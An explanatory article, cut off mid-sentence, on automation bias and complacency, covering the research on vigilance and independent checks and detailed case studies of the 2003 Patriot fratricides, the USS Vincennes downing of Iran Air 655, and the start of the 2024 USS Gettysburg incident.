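# Accidents and disasters attributed to automation bias and complacency

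## How people come to follow a machine against other evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence justifies. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its possible failures require, usually because it has worked well so far. Accident investigators more often use "overreliance", a looser term for either or both.

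In the accidents attributed to automation bias and complacency, a machine was wrong or had stopped working, and its operator carried on as if it were right. Some of these machines supplied something the operator needed, such as the identity of an aircraft on a radar screen, a ship's position, a driver's route or the dose of a drug. Others did the driving or flying themselves. "Operator" here means anyone who uses or supervises the machine, such as a soldier, pilot, nurse or motorist.

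### Bias, complacency and two kinds of error

A traveller shows automation bias when she keeps waiting for a train because the departure board still lists it, even though a guard has just announced that it is cancelled. A householder shows complacency when he stops testing his smoke alarm because it has passed every test so far.

Either habit can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when a spell-checker suggests changing a correctly spelt surname and the writer clicks "accept". An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the same writer sends a letter with "form" where she meant "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it.

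Researchers define automation bias in slightly different ways, and the difference matters for accidents. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use the machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Under this definition, the cues serve as a mental shortcut, and the operator never looks for other evidence. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe people who favour the machine's recommendation over their own judgement even when better information is available. Both kinds of error happen. A ship's officer who never looks out of the window may run aground, and so may one who looks, sees a lighthouse in the wrong place and believes the screen anyway, but a remedy for one mistake may not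 prevent the other.

Trusting a machine that turns out to be wrong is not in itself a bias. If its output was the best evidence anyone had at the time, following it was sensible, and the accident must have another explanation. Researchers still disagree about whether automation bias and complacency are distinct, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably.

### Why people check a reliable machine less

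If a machine errs once in 10,000 uses and each check takes one minute, an operator who checks every time will spend about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to catch one error. She will learn from each of the other 9,999 checks that checking was unnecessary. Whether the checking is worth the time depends on what the error would do. It isn't worth four weeks for a spell-checker but may be for a missile battery, though even there the operator has to check every day and may never see the benefit in her career.

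People can become worse at supervising a machine when it is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study that compares US military cadets with the general public, quotes an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more reliable machine can still be safer overall, even if its operator catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that one machine errs once in 100 uses and its operator catches nine errors in ten, so that one error gets through in every 1,000 uses. If a better machine errs once in 1,000 uses and its operator catches only half of the errors, one gets through in every 2,000 uses.

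Effort matters as much as rarity. Romeo and Conti describe the bias as partly a case of people's general tendency to minimize mental effort. They also report, from earlier work, that undue trust is more likely when the machine's work is harder to verify. A heavy workload makes this worse. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when an operator has several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Romeo and Conti add that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, if it is demanding enough.

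A machine's suggestion can outweigh contrary evidence even when an expert has that evidence in view. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system appear reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. Part of each drop may reflect correct suggestions raising the scores, rather than wrong ones lowering them. The AI system was also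 simulated, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to clinical practice.

The longer people watch for a rare signal, the more often they miss it. Psychologists call this decline the "vigilance decrement". *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research on it, beginning with Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that safety procedures that only tell operators to stay alert are unlikely to prevent the decline.

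Researchers still dispute why detection falls off. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may see as well as before but want to be surer before they report anything, or they may stop looking for a while because their eyes or thoughts have wandered. Klein and Feltmate expect several of these causes to operate together, in proportions that vary with the situation. They describe an explanation from Craig, who analysed 30 published studies and argued that people begin a watch expecting more signals than actually come, then cut back their reports towards the true rate. This explanation fits reliable machines well, because the operator of a machine that has not failed in five years is adjusting to a rate close to zero.

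It is less certain how far these laboratory findings apply in a cockpit or control room. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work that found performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes. They acknowledge that experienced operators can compensate in some settings, and that nobody has established whether attention has a hard biological limit. Their paper argues for redesigning jobs around human limits, so it is best read as advocacy. But the engineering psychologist John Hawley, who worked on the US Army's study of its own friendly-fire incidents, came to the same view of monitoring work from practical experience. His 2017 report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes designers who automate a task because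 the machine presumably does it better than a person, then leave the person to notice the machine's mistakes. He wrote that people are "very poor" at that work.

### What makes a check independent

An operator whose attention has slipped can still recover if other evidence contradicts the machine, but only if that evidence comes from an independent check, one that does not use the same data as the machine. A sailor can check a satellite position by taking a compass bearing on a church tower, but reading the same satellite position off a second screen gives him no new evidence.

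Suppose, using invented figures, that the satellite receiver gives a wrong position in one hour out of 1,000 and the compass bearing is wrong one time in 100. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 100,000 hours, and even then they will agree only if their errors happen to match. If the bearing is replaced with a second screen on the same receiver, the chance that both screens show a wrong position is still one in 1,000, because both display the receiver's errors. The screens will also agree when the receiver is wrong, and most people find agreement reassuring. The second screen protects against a fault in the first screen, but not against a fault in the receiver.

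Two instruments may have separate sensors and still rely on the same chart, database or manually entered figure, and this shared source can be hard to spot. A second person is not automatically an independent check either. A colleague who hears the answer before confirming it has probably checked little, and if she confirms it by reading the same screen, she has checked only that the first person read it correctly. Sharpe and colleagues also worry that members of a team working with one AI system may each reasonably assume that the others, or the system, will catch a failure. They say that researchers have done very little empirical work on this so far, so the worry is plausible but largely untested.

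### Five questions to ask of each accident

"The operator trusted the computer" is true of nearly every accident of this kind and explains very little. Five narrower questions get further.

1. What went into the machine? It may have been a sensor reading, a figure that someone typed, or an entry in a database that was correct some years ago. A machine can work exactly as its designers intended and still give a wrong answer if the input was wrong.
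2. What did the machine show? The exact symbol, number or sound matters, and so does silence. A display that shows a guess in the same way as a measurement gives the operator no reason to treat them differently.
3. What contrary evidence was within reach? Contrary evidence is information that conflicted with what the machine showed and that the operator could have got at before the harm. The condition of reach is a strict one. A document in another building does not count against a crew with one minute to decide, although it may well count against the organisation that left it there.
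4. Why did nobody use that evidence? Common candidates are lack of time, other work, poor training, a long run of false alarms, or a display that put the crucial item on a different page. This is usually the hardest question to answer well, because the evidence often comes from people's memories after the event, and sometimes the only people who knew are dead.
5. What did the official inquiry find? Its own wording matters here, since "overreliance", "inattention" and "inadequate design" place the fault differently even where everyone agrees on the facts.

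The third question, whether contrary evidence was available to the operator, is enough to classify most cases. If there was none, the operator cannot have given it too little weight, so what happened was not automation bias.

### What the different inquiries are for

An accident may lead to several official proceedings with different aims. Safety boards, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigate to prevent future accidents. NTSB investigations end with a statement of "probable cause", the board's formal finding on why the accident happened, which is not a finding of legal liability. The board may also name contributing factors, conditions that helped bring the accident about but were not its main cause. In aviation, an international rule separates safety investigations from blame. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), published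 by ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, gives prevention as the sole objective of an investigation and treats any proceedings over blame or liability as separate. The usual argument for the rule is that people speak more freely to an investigator who is not building a case against them.

Military inquiries tell commanders what went wrong in an operation and what to change. Depending on the country and the type of inquiry, they may also consider whether anyone should face discipline. Very often the armed service is investigating itself. Inquiries need not settle on a single culprit. According to Brookings, a Royal Air Force board attributed the loss of a jet in 2003 to a combination of technical and procedural factors. A criminal court decides only whether a particular person or company committed an offence. In English-speaking countries the prosecution must prove this beyond reasonable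 doubt, so an acquittal may mean only that the proof fell short. Civil courts decide who must pay for the harm. They generally need to find only that a claim is more likely than not to be true, and in many places they can split the fault by percentage between the operator, the employer and the manufacturer.

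## Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly jets with the Patriot, a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Three airmen died. The pilot of a third jet fired on a Patriot battery whose radar was tracking the jet. The military calls firing on one's own or allied forces "fratricide". In both shootdowns, the Patriot's computer labelled a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, and soldiers acted on the label.

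### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit side by side. One is an officer who decides what a target is and whether to engage it, and the other is an assistant who helps to identify targets and fires the missile. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. An engagement goes roughly like this:

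1. The radar detects an object and follows its path, which produces a "track".
2. The computer compares the track with stored criteria and classifies it, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's own emissions).
3. The battery sends an IFF query. IFF, or "identification friend or foe", is a coded radio exchange in which equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically.
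4. A symbol on the screen shows the crew the result.
5. The battery fires or holds fire. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that in semi-automatic mode nothing happens until an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can still abort the missile in flight.

A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence may mean that the target is an enemy missile, that a friendly aircraft's transponder is broken, or that the battery lacks the right codes. Too many queries can also jam a transponder. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an Army briefing that listed this jamming among the problems seen in tests and exercises before the war, and said that electronic identification in general had a "low reliability".

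Patriot crews have little time to identify a target. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of MIT student slides, put the identification step at 10 to 60 seconds and the flight time of one type of Iraqi missile at three to four minutes.

### The British Tornado

The official date for the loss of the Royal Air Force Tornado is 22 March 2003. Some accounts give 23 March because the missile struck at 23:48 Greenwich time, which was 02:48 the next day in Kuwait. The jet was returning to its base there and had just begun to descend.

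The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming at them. They got no reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

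The computer applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too broad. They covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a jet descending to land also fit them. The RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria that produced the symbol, so a crew who took the missing reply as separate confirmation would have been counting the same evidence twice.

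IFF failed on both sides. The battery could send queries in Mode 4, the encrypted form, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the board thought this might explain the missing codes. If the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, Mode 1 codes would not have saved the aircraft, but the board still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

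The crew had little access to evidence that contradicted the system. Headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace but could share it with them only through a relayed radio call. The crew's best option was to wait, since the board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is hard for people who believe a missile is coming at them, and the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Knowing more about the enemy might also have helped. Anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. But the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms.

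Sources disagree on how long they had. Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The British figure is probably more reliable because it comes from an inquiry into this one event, though the two figures may measure different stages of the engagement.

The official explanations also differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's IFF, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the Pentagon blamed an incorrect IFF setting "in major part". The RAF board concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off, accidentally or deliberately. Five of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned the Patriot: its classification criteria, its rules of engagement,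 its firing doctrine and training, its IFF procedures and the battery's isolation.

### The American F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a Central Command announcement reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

It is unclear whether the Patriot's computer identified the F-16 as hostile or friendly. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar misidentified the jet as an enemy. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) also reports that the crew was sheltering, from mortar fire, but says the software apparently recognised the jet as friendly. Neither is an official finding, and StrategyPage is a weak source. If both are right about the crew, nobody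 was at the screen to rely on what it showed, so "automation bias" is the wrong description of what happened inside the battery. Leaving the weapon unsupervised on automatic may have been complacency, but that is hard to argue if mortar shells were landing nearby.

The pilot made an identification error too. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the battery was believed to be an enemy one. The pilot knew from the radar lock that something on the ground was tracking him, but not necessarily whose it was. He had reason to be nervous. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews who had to manoeuvre hard and make "frantic calls" to get Patriot radars to release them.

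### The Navy F/A-18C

On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18C Hornet near Karbala in central Iraq, killing him as he flew back to his aircraft carrier. This time the label was "tactical ballistic missile", the kind of short-range missile that the Patriot crews were mainly there to stop.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command centre, which also designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, also identified the jet as a missile and decided that it was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that it was a missile.

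The three matching reports may not have been independent, which would make them weaker evidence. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes weeks of false missile tracks on Patriot screens. Riggs, a television reporter who lived with one of the battalions, saw an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into an operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers who were watching what looked like an incoming missile. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Hawley attributes the track that led to White's death to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

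Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of the Patriot, suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that such tracks might arise when two similar radars follow the same aircraft. A radar works out distance by timing an echo, and each microsecond corresponds to about 150 metres. If one radar picked up an echo of the other's pulse and timed it as its own, an error of 100 microseconds would put the aircraft 15 kilometres from its true position. A series of such errors could form a track where nothing was flying. Postol calls this explanation a guess, but if he is right, the second radar was not an independent check and may have helped create the false track that it seemed to confirm.

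According to Central Command, the command centre ordered the two missiles fired, but Hawley describes a misunderstanding. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had put launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. When the false track appeared, the battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have readied the launchers. Hawley says that there was no ballistic missile for the Patriot missile to hit, and that its seeker found White's jet instead.

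Riggs, relying on unnamed sources, also describes an order to ready the launchers followed by an automated launch, which partly supports Hawley's version. What happened may never be settled, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

The crew's console had contrary evidence in a tab that showed further data on a track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources say the missiles launched before anyone could check it. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's system also misidentified the other Hornet in White's flight as a ballistic missile. That crew had more time. Despite orders to launch, its officers held fire while they examined the flight data, and the Hornet survived. If the sources are reliable, this comparison is the best evidence that time to check mattered more than any general willingness to believe the machine.

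An Army board later decided that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an F-18. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the investigation also found violations of standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details, so it is unclear how much the violations contributed.

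Unlike the battery that hit the Tornado, these stations could communicate with each other, but they had no source of information independent of Patriot radars. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal list of lessons from the war, includes a failure to receive early warning of ballistic missile launches over the data networks and notes that Patriot units in different countries did not tell each other about the anomalies they had seen. Neither Hawley nor Riggs mentions an IFF reply from White's jet.

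According to Riggs, the day after the shootdown the battery displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once and lost contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to fire but no longer trusted the system, and they took no action. The supposed missiles were probably friendly aircraft.

### How often a "hostile" label would be wrong

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (single flights by single aircraft) in 30 days and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every engagement. With so many friendly flights, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

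Suppose the Patriot system has one chance per flight to mistake an aircraft for a missile, and it labels all nine real missiles correctly. The error rates below are invented because the public reports don't give a measured rate.

| Friendly flights mislabelled | False "missile" labels | True "missile" labels | Share of labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
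| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |

In the middle row, the system handles 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, but four out of five of its warnings are false. The exact number of missiles makes little difference. The Arms Control Association mentions another nine that Patriots did not fire at, and including them would lower the share of false warnings in that row only to 69%. Assuming one chance of error per flight does not exaggerate the problem either, since some 60 Patriot units were deployed and the task force put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. At two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would still produce two false labels.

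If the same system faced 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce one false label for every 1,000 true ones, and a crew would be right to trust the system. The task force likewise said that the Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for conditions with many friendly jets in the air.

A crew may be justified in firing at a target labeled as a missile even if the label is probably wrong. Bertuccelli points out that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken shot at a military aircraft would kill fewer than ten. But a crew with 20 seconds to spare should use them to check the label, because it will often turn out to be wrong.

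Another figure often cited for the shootdowns is that 18% of Patriot engagements were fratricides. It comes from the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley, who led an assessment of the incidents, counted two fratricides in 11 US engagements. The other nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles. The percentage is a poor measure of how often the computer was wrong, because it leaves out every false track that crews recognised in time. With so few engagements, one fewer shootdown would also have lowered it to 10%. The loss rate per sortie is more useful to a pilot, at two in 41,000, or about one in 20,000.

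### Training and "undisciplined automation"

The laboratory's assessment began after Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, complained of the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry files, interviewing people and watching crews train, and concluded that the problem had started decades earlier.

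Hawley calls the first cause "undisciplined automation", meaning automating tasks without due regard for the effect on the remaining operators. Operators had to handle whatever the system could not, but designers paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train for them. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. The Army assumed that crews would compensate, never tested that assumption, and did not cover the known faults in their training.

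According to Hawley, the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there is far more traffic and a mistake is much easier to make. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, crews were told not to use automatic mode. But the system seemed to do very well against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army began to rely on it. The Army then assigned less experienced crews and trained them less. According to the Army briefing in Government Executive, officers' skills at keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The Army's own inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills".

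Hawley uses the term "automation bias" for what the crews did, but he warns against blaming them because they behaved as the Army had taught them to. He is not a neutral witness, because he had warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the Army had ignored him. But the Defense Science Board also found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software", and recommended giving them more control.

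The task force's other two findings were that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that the air defence systems did not share a reliable picture of the sky. More sceptical crews would not have fixed either problem. They might have saved White, whose speed was available at the press of a tab, but the crew that fired on the Tornado would still have had no transponder reply, a poor radio link and a minute to question the display.

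Some remedies dealt with the equipment. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Army added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

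Crews and their training proved harder to change. By 2017, Hawley reported, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

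## Misidentified aircraft aboard USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

The Patriot's computer classified targets itself, sometimes wrongly. Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system, leaves much more of that judgement to its crew. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. On 22 December 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook two US Navy jets over the Red Sea for missiles, shooting down one and narrowly missing the other.

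### What Aegis shows its crew

Aegis combines a long-range radar, the SPY-1, with computers that track many targets at once and share the tracks with other ships. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is the official account of how the Vincennes crew used Aegis. It contains a report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments from two of his superiors, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

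The captain and his senior officers sat in the ship's combat information center in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed ships and aircraft as symbols, each with a line indicating its movement, and an operator could attach a short label to any symbol. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. To see it, someone had to look at the character readout, a small display on his own console. The readout gave the altitude but not its rate of change, so he had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

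Crowe wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew had to work that out from where the aircraft took off, its course, speed and altitude, any radar signals it gave off, whether its pilot answered the radio, and its IFF replies. Mode II of IFF is military, but both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, so a Mode III reply fits an airliner but does not rule out a fighter.

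US directives in the Gulf required ships to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" until they had reason to think otherwise. Crist ordered a correction to that guidance after the shootdown.

### The seven minutes of Flight 655

The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport in Iran. The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. One of its two guns had jammed, and the ship heeled sharply as it turned at 30 knots to aim the other. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

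| Greenwich time | The aircraft, according to the ship's recordings | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Appears on radar 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | The crew is firing on the speedboats |
| 06:49–06:50 | Closing and climbing | Radio warnings begin; the crew hears that the aircraft is an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | Captain William Rogers gets permission to fire at 20 miles if it does not turn away |
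| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 to 16 miles away, still climbing | The crew hears that the aircraft is descending; Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the aircraft |

Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected none of the radar signals he would expect from a fighter. The pilot never answered the warnings, and nobody knows whether he heard any of them. Cox (2018), director of the Navy's history office, points out in *The Fog of War* that none went out on air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was talking to controllers in English for much of the flight.

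### One IFF reply from the wrong place

The F-14 identification began with an identification friend or foe (IFF) unit that accepted replies only from a chosen distance. As the airliner took off, the identification supervisor set the distance to cover Bandar Abbas. The setting did not follow the aircraft, so he would have had to keep adjusting it by hand as the airliner flew away. In the first minutes of the flight, the unit registered a Mode II reply with code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

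The airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. Crist thought the Mode II reply had plausibly come from a military aircraft on the ground, and that ducting, an atmospheric effect that channels radio waves, had carried it further than usual. The reply came only once, and nobody could verify its source. The SPY-1 system held only the airliner's correct Mode III code.

According to Cox, the officer coordinating air defence saw no contradiction, because Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit in both modes. To check, he had a sailor look for the flight in the airline timetable. The sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else took up the idea.

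Crowe did not think the F-14 label was critical. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He may well be right, but that is more a reason to criticise the default than to defend the identification. A crew that starts from "hostile" needs evidence that an aircraft is harmless, and a Mode III reply wasn't enough.

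### A climbing aircraft reported as descending

When the aircraft was 12 to 15 miles away, the petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator reported that it was losing altitude, and then that it was dropping 1,000 feet per mile and speeding up towards the ship. Yet the recordings show a continuous climb from take-off until the missiles hit. Crowe called the error "by far the most puzzling mistake". Crist concluded that the man could not have been reading from his console, which would have shown the opposite.

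The coordinator repeated the report whenever there was a gap on the internal voice circuit, and by the end he was yelling. He testified that he didn't want the gun battle to distract people from the aircraft. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he said, meaning people he had worked with and found reliable. Rogers did not usually read the figures, and he had set his display to show the speedboats. Three other sailors supported the coordinator, but Crowe wasn't sure that they had reached the same view independently.

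Rogers had also rearranged his team for the Gulf. He moved his best air defence officer into the advisory post, which left an inexperienced officer in the job that should have provided a second check on the reports. Crist thought this weakened the team, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen it.

Cox gives a different explanation. Rogers asked about the aircraft using the track number 4474. By then the computer had matched the airliner to track 4131, from the frigate USS Sides, and had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Someone answered that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 380 knots.

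The reassigned number would explain the reports of a descending aircraft and make the mistake partly one of design, but it fits less well with the rest of the official account. According to Fogarty's summary, the airliner had number 4131 within seconds of its detection, several minutes before anyone reported a descent. The reassignment also does not explain why the coordinator kept repeating that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. Possibly the number was reassigned and the team also repeated one wrong answer because they expected to hear it.

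Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the reports mattered. Crowe placed the first report only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. He doubted that this information alone had settled the decision, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal" and said the adviser gave Rogers false information over the final minute and 40 seconds. Rogers testified that altitude was one of many pieces of information.

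### Stress, expectation and better displays

The crew's memories differed so much from the recordings that Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They attributed the differences to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is certain of what is happening may reject data that don't fit and misperceive things in a way that keeps the story consistent. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was flying towards his ship and ignoring its warnings, and an attacking fighter might be expected to descend. The specialists thought that fatigue, stress and combat had made the misperception more likely.

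The specialists' explanation is plausible, but they reached it already knowing how the incident had ended. They arrived after the formal hearing had closed. Crist called their explanation the most reasonable one available, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Crowe's recommendations on displays don't depend on which explanation is right. After seeing a mock-up of the system, he wrote that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the vital data on the large screens so that officers would not have to keep looking back and forth, and he suggested that these screens also show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He also wanted officers to confirm or reject important reports, especially ones that changed their understanding of the situation just before firing. Crist proposed that the Navy include the effects of stress in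 its battle simulations.

Crowe also wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. That judgement is compatible with asking for a redesign, because a system can record every altitude correctly and still display it in a way that a busy officer will miss. Fogarty did not recommend disciplining anyone.

The Vincennes is a doubtful example of automation bias because the computer's data was accurate. The computer did not automatically label the airliner as an F-14, and it showed the correct altitude throughout. If the officers had given its figures more weight, they would have noticed that the airliner was climbing, but they trusted their colleagues instead. The best evidence for automation bias is that the identification team treated a single Mode II reply as decisive. Even then, the IFF unit had probably detected a real signal, which the crew attributed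 to the wrong aircraft.

### What USS Sides knew

A clearer example comes from USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles to the east with a less capable radar than the Vincennes. Cox reports that its captain, Commander David Carlson, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, and then tested the claim. His crew sent radio warnings, which went unanswered. He then ordered them to point the ship's missile radar at the aircraft, because a military pilot with a radar warning receiver would probably react. The aircraft carried on as before. It gave off no signals typical of an F-14, and the frigate's radar showed it climbing gradually. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner.

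He did not pass this on, because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did.

Carlson set aside good evidence of his own in favour of Aegis, whose display he could not see. His trust in it was partly reasonable, because Aegis had the better radar and could track more targets at longer range. But a better radar does not identify an aircraft's type, which was the question at issue, and Carlson received the Vincennes crew's interpretation rather than the radar data. Both radars showed the aircraft climbing.

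Trust in the machine may not have been the only reason Carlson stayed silent. According to Crowe's account, Rogers had taken tactical command of the Sides, so Carlson was also deferring to the officer in charge. A message might not have saved the airliner anyway, because Rogers had minutes to decide, was fighting speedboats, and had a team shouting that the aircraft was diving at him. Still, Rogers never got a second captain's opinion based on a separate radar, which was the best independent check anyone could have offered.

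Cox mentions that other captains in the area had also judged the aircraft to be an airliner. Some officers blamed Rogers's aggressive handling of his ship more than any confusion over data. He had pursued the speedboats into Iranian waters against standing orders, which helps explain why he had so little time or attention for the aircraft.

### The Gettysburg's missing information

In December 2024, the Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. The group had launched air strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had retaliated sooner than the crews expected. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, with more drones reported in the air. The Navy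 jets were returning to the carrier.

The Navy's investigation runs to 152 pages. Air Force Times notes that the Navy redacted many of its conclusions before releasing it in December 2025. Even so, it describes several sources of information failing or weakening at about the same time:

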